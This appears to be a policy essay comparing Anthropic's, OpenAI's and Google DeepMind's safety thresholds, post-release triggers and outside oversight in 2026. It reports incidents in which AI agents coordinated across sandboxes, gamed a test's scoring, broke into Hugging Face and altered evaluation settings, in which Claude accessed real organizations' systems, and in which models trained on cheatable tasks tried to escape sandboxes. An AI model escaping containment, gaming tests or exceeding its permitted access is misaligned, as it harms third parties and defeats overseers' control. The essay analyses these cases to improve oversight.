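Faster AI research could bring the other dangerous capabilities before developers have prepared for them, so Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for research automation. The company reaches it if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation and even greater acceleration is likely to follow.

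Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. Suppose that in an ordinary year a company uses three times as much computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Two such years produce an 81-fold gain, so the rate doubles when the company achieves that in one year, rather than an 18-fold gain. Anthropic has to compare the new rate with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest progress it has seen over an extended period without such help.

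The Indian Express reported that METR estimated the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold of 2 lies well inside that interval, so wording the threshold more carefully would not settle whether Anthropic had crossed it. If the interval is read as a rough probability distribution, the chance that the true ratio exceeds 2 is about 40%.

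The August report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not. In November, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that, on her own reading of the evidence and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold (thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

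Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so its warnings to investors show how its view changed. On October 26 it wrote that it might recognize a significant acceleration only after it had occurred. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and that it might meet the threshold imminently, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026). On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

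Using expectations is sensible because benchmark scores lag behind the research, which is finished before anyone can test the resulting model. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they haven't seen, and Zinner points out that Anthropic did not specify which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

It is also unclear what the threshold now requires. The policy requires outside review of a risk report if the report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. The day before the November 10 filing, Anthropic published its assessment that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed it. So the company as a whole has met the threshold, but perhaps no single model counts as highly capable. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications". Under Leveson's method, Anthropic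 would have written down its response before the threshold was reached.

### Safeguards before release and triggers afterwards

Frontier developers' policies mostly set requirements that must be met before a release, such as certain safeguards for a model that can do something dangerous. A trigger that applies after release is instead meant to detect when the model or its safeguards no longer match the assessment that justified the release.

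The table compares Anthropic's policy with the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts an assessment | Three to six months since the last report, or a model that is significantly more capable or risky | A new frontier model, an unexpected jump in capability, or a significant change in how people can use a model | Early-warning tests that reach an alert level, or a new version with meaningful new capabilities |
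| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| What the company can hold back | Training, internal use and release | Release at the "high" level, and further development at the "critical" level | Release, and large internal deployments of models that could automate AI research |

OpenAI's rule about changed use comes closest to an operating envelope. Under this rule, a model that was safe to offer as a chatbot may need a new assessment when customers can retrain it, even though the original model has not changed.

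Anthropic's fixed interval helps because a report comes due even if nobody has noticed a problem. But the policy does not list incidents among the reasons for an analysis between regular reports. If a safeguard fails in the week after a report appears, the policy would let Anthropic wait up to six months to publish an account, though it may choose to publish one at once, as it did in the summer of 2026.

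One safeguard failed for much longer, from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic had released models with classifiers to block help with biological weapons, but the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. After discovering the gap, Anthropic retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

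This failure would have been easy to measure by counting exchanges without a classifier result, with a limit of zero. Checking 100 exchanges from each platform would have revealed the gap on the first day. A sample of 100 from all traffic might have missed it. If the contractors' platforms produced one exchange in 1,000, that sample would have included one of theirs less than 10% of the time. Checking every platform also requires a complete list of them, and an incomplete list may have been the original mistake.

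### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of AI agents, each in its own closed environment, or sandbox. It assumed that the agents could not communicate with each other or interfere with outside systems. Both parts of that assumption failed, and agents broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes findings by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization. Between July 7 and 13, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used a shared message board that nobody had authorized, and about 700 joined the attack. They found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept the result. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

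A threshold should have shortened the time from breach to containment. A single message between two supposedly isolated agents would have shown that the assumption of isolation was false, and software could have stopped the whole test then. Instead the agents had days to work together. According to an OpenAI statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), on July 19 five agents built on others' work to reach OpenAI's own research computers and change evaluation settings. The agents could still act outside the test, whatever OpenAI had stopped by then.

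OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and let two METR researchers and one from Redwood investigate at its offices. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that they had six days and concentrated on the period OpenAI had defined. Six days was enough to describe how the agents behaved, but a short time to find out why several layers of protection failed. The Decoder reported that METR has since urged companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation.

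Anthropic then found that one of its own isolation assumptions had failed. It had told Claude during cybersecurity tests that it was in a simulation without internet access, but an error in a partner's setup had connected Claude to the real internet. Claude gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems in four incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company discovered them by searching old records. A scan of 141,000 transcripts found three, which Anthropic disclosed on July 30. The scan missed some transcripts, and the fourth incident, from January, came to light in August.

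Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to examine more closely, and Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is reassuring about the past, but a search conducted months later can't prevent the intrusions it finds.

The company's changes address that delay. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026) reports that Anthropic admitted it should not have relied on a single layer of defence. Software now monitors for attempts to leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the test and alerts a person. Partners must verify that the test environment is isolated before a test begins. Anthropic also paused many tests that give models internet access (Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

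Better isolation addresses only part of the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blames the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task and their tendency to explain away evidence that they were no longer in a simulation. Anthropic had begun work on a possible cause before the incidents became public. In April 2026 it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of the environments, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating. ITmedia reported that when researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, it tried to escape from simulated sandboxes and attack other systems. The share of training tasks that reward cheating could therefore be a leading indicator of isolation failures.

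### What companies have paused

Anthropic has now paused test runs, changes to training and the training of a model. On November 30, 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of its next frontier model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. He said the delay was meant to give the company time to meet a higher standard of security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it (Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

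Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the same announcement as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Employees can still use a model that is held back from the public, and according to the August report, much of the misalignment risk comes from internal use. Delaying training means that no one, including employees, has a stronger model to use for some weeks.

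Six weeks is a substantial delay by the industry's standards, since Amodei puts the gap between leading American companies at only a few months. But to make the January date a return condition, Anthropic would need to specify what security test and alignment results it requires before training starts, and what happens if it doesn't have them by then.

### Rules from outside the companies

The EU is more explicit than the companies about when an assessment has lapsed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed its voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which requires a safety and security report for each of the riskiest models. The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. Examples include a material change in the model's capabilities (for instance, through new tools)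 or in its use, a serious incident or near miss, and evidence that the original tests were not valid.

An incident with a similar model from another company also counts, so the break-in at Hugging Face could have been a reason for Anthropic to re-examine its own isolation, even if nothing had gone wrong at Anthropic. If a change to a model already on the market calls for an updated report, the developer must complete the report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, a developer generally has to provide an updated report at least every six months. "Materially" has no numerical definition, but a regulator can challenge the developer's reading of it.

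Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). These powers are separate from the duties for high-risk systems such as sepsis alerts. Reuters reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the escapes from test environments. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could act on a model's release but not on the internal use that worries Anthropic most.

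American oversight is still voluntary. The White House accord of September 29, 2026 commits the leading developers to independent external auditors. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The auditors will therefore start before there are agreed standards to audit against. The standards could still be useful if they require companies to record each safety assumption, the signal that it has lapsed, and who may stop the system.

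The companies have also promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts with access like an employee's. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first and will pay for the work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. METR depends less on Anthropic's business, and Anthropic has said it will give six METR employees similar access. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that this access remains at the company's discretion.

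Giving an outside assessor access doesn't let the public check its findings. METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but defended the redactions, saying that publishing the causes of the speedup could help competitors go faster too. His concern is reasonable, but it applies much less to sharing the evidence with a regulator or auditor bound to secrecy than to publishing it.

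### Fixed limits and judgement

Anthropic's main argument for judgement is that measurements are immature. In 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance because they might miss a new risk or raise an alarm far too early. By August 2026, ai.rud.is noted, the best task-based tests of automated research had become saturated, meaning that models scored so highly that a better model could hardly score higher. A limit set on such a test would either have been crossed long ago or fail to detect further improvement. Anthropic has also warned that seemingly minor design choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice, can change a result.

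The argument against relying on judgement is that a company can reinterpret a limit when following it becomes expensive. Anthropic publishes its changes and its reasons, so outsiders can examine how its thresholds have moved.

| Date | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The ability to replicate autonomously leads to more testing, and no longer automatically to stricter safeguards | At the level first considered, it would not need them |
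| October 2024 | Full assessments at least every six months of improvements, instead of three | Frequent testing left too little time for better testing |
| May 2025 | The security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | The main threat is many users getting around safeguards, not theft by a few employees |
| February 2026 | Anthropic no longer promises to keep its own risk acceptable whatever competitors do | If it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace |
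| May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | The new definition fits the threat better |
| July 2026 | The research threshold excludes AI help that merely offsets a slowdown from other causes | The threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration |

Each reason is plausible, but at least four of the six changes made a requirement easier to meet. The May 2025 change relaxed a standard in the same month that Anthropic first released models under it. This looks like what Denney and Pai call practical drift. Other revisions were stricter. The 2026 versions introduced risk reports and outside review, and let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, request a review and approve the reviewers.

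The July change deserves the closest look because it took effect a week before the date that the August report covers. It probably did not affect the result, because it concerns a case in which AI progress stays level or slows, and Anthropic's progress was speeding up. But the reasoning leaves out the risk that people will understand less of what happens in the laboratory if AI does more and more of the research, even while overall progress stays level.

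The February change matters most. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a critic's complaint that Anthropic abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only if it is clearly in the lead or has strong evidence that all its close competitors have contained the risk. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Neither condition holds in a close race with a careless competitor, when commercial pressure is likely to be strongest.

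The same two Anthropic officials, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and propose changes to the policy, which adds to the problem. The board has to approve those changes after consulting the trust, which is a real check. The board and the trust must also both approve a risk report when the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing. But for an ordinary report, both bodies learn of the decision after the two officials have made it.

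David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in 2026, thinks the debate needs to address the companies' culture, not just particular rules (thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). He is probably right that determined people can get around any rule. But outsiders can't easily verify that a company has a good culture, and a written limit gives employees something definite to cite when they object.

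Measurement is too immature to judge a model's safety by one test score, but that is little reason to avoid fixed limits on simple facts, such as whether a classifier ran, whether isolated agents exchanged messages, or how many days have passed since the last assessment. For capability, crossing a numerical threshold could trigger a review in which people decide whether the model is safe. For example, if the time horizon had grown by half, Anthropic would have 30 days to publish a new assessment, whether or not it considered the growth significant. A false alarm would take some staff time, and the company could not avoid the review by redefining "significant".
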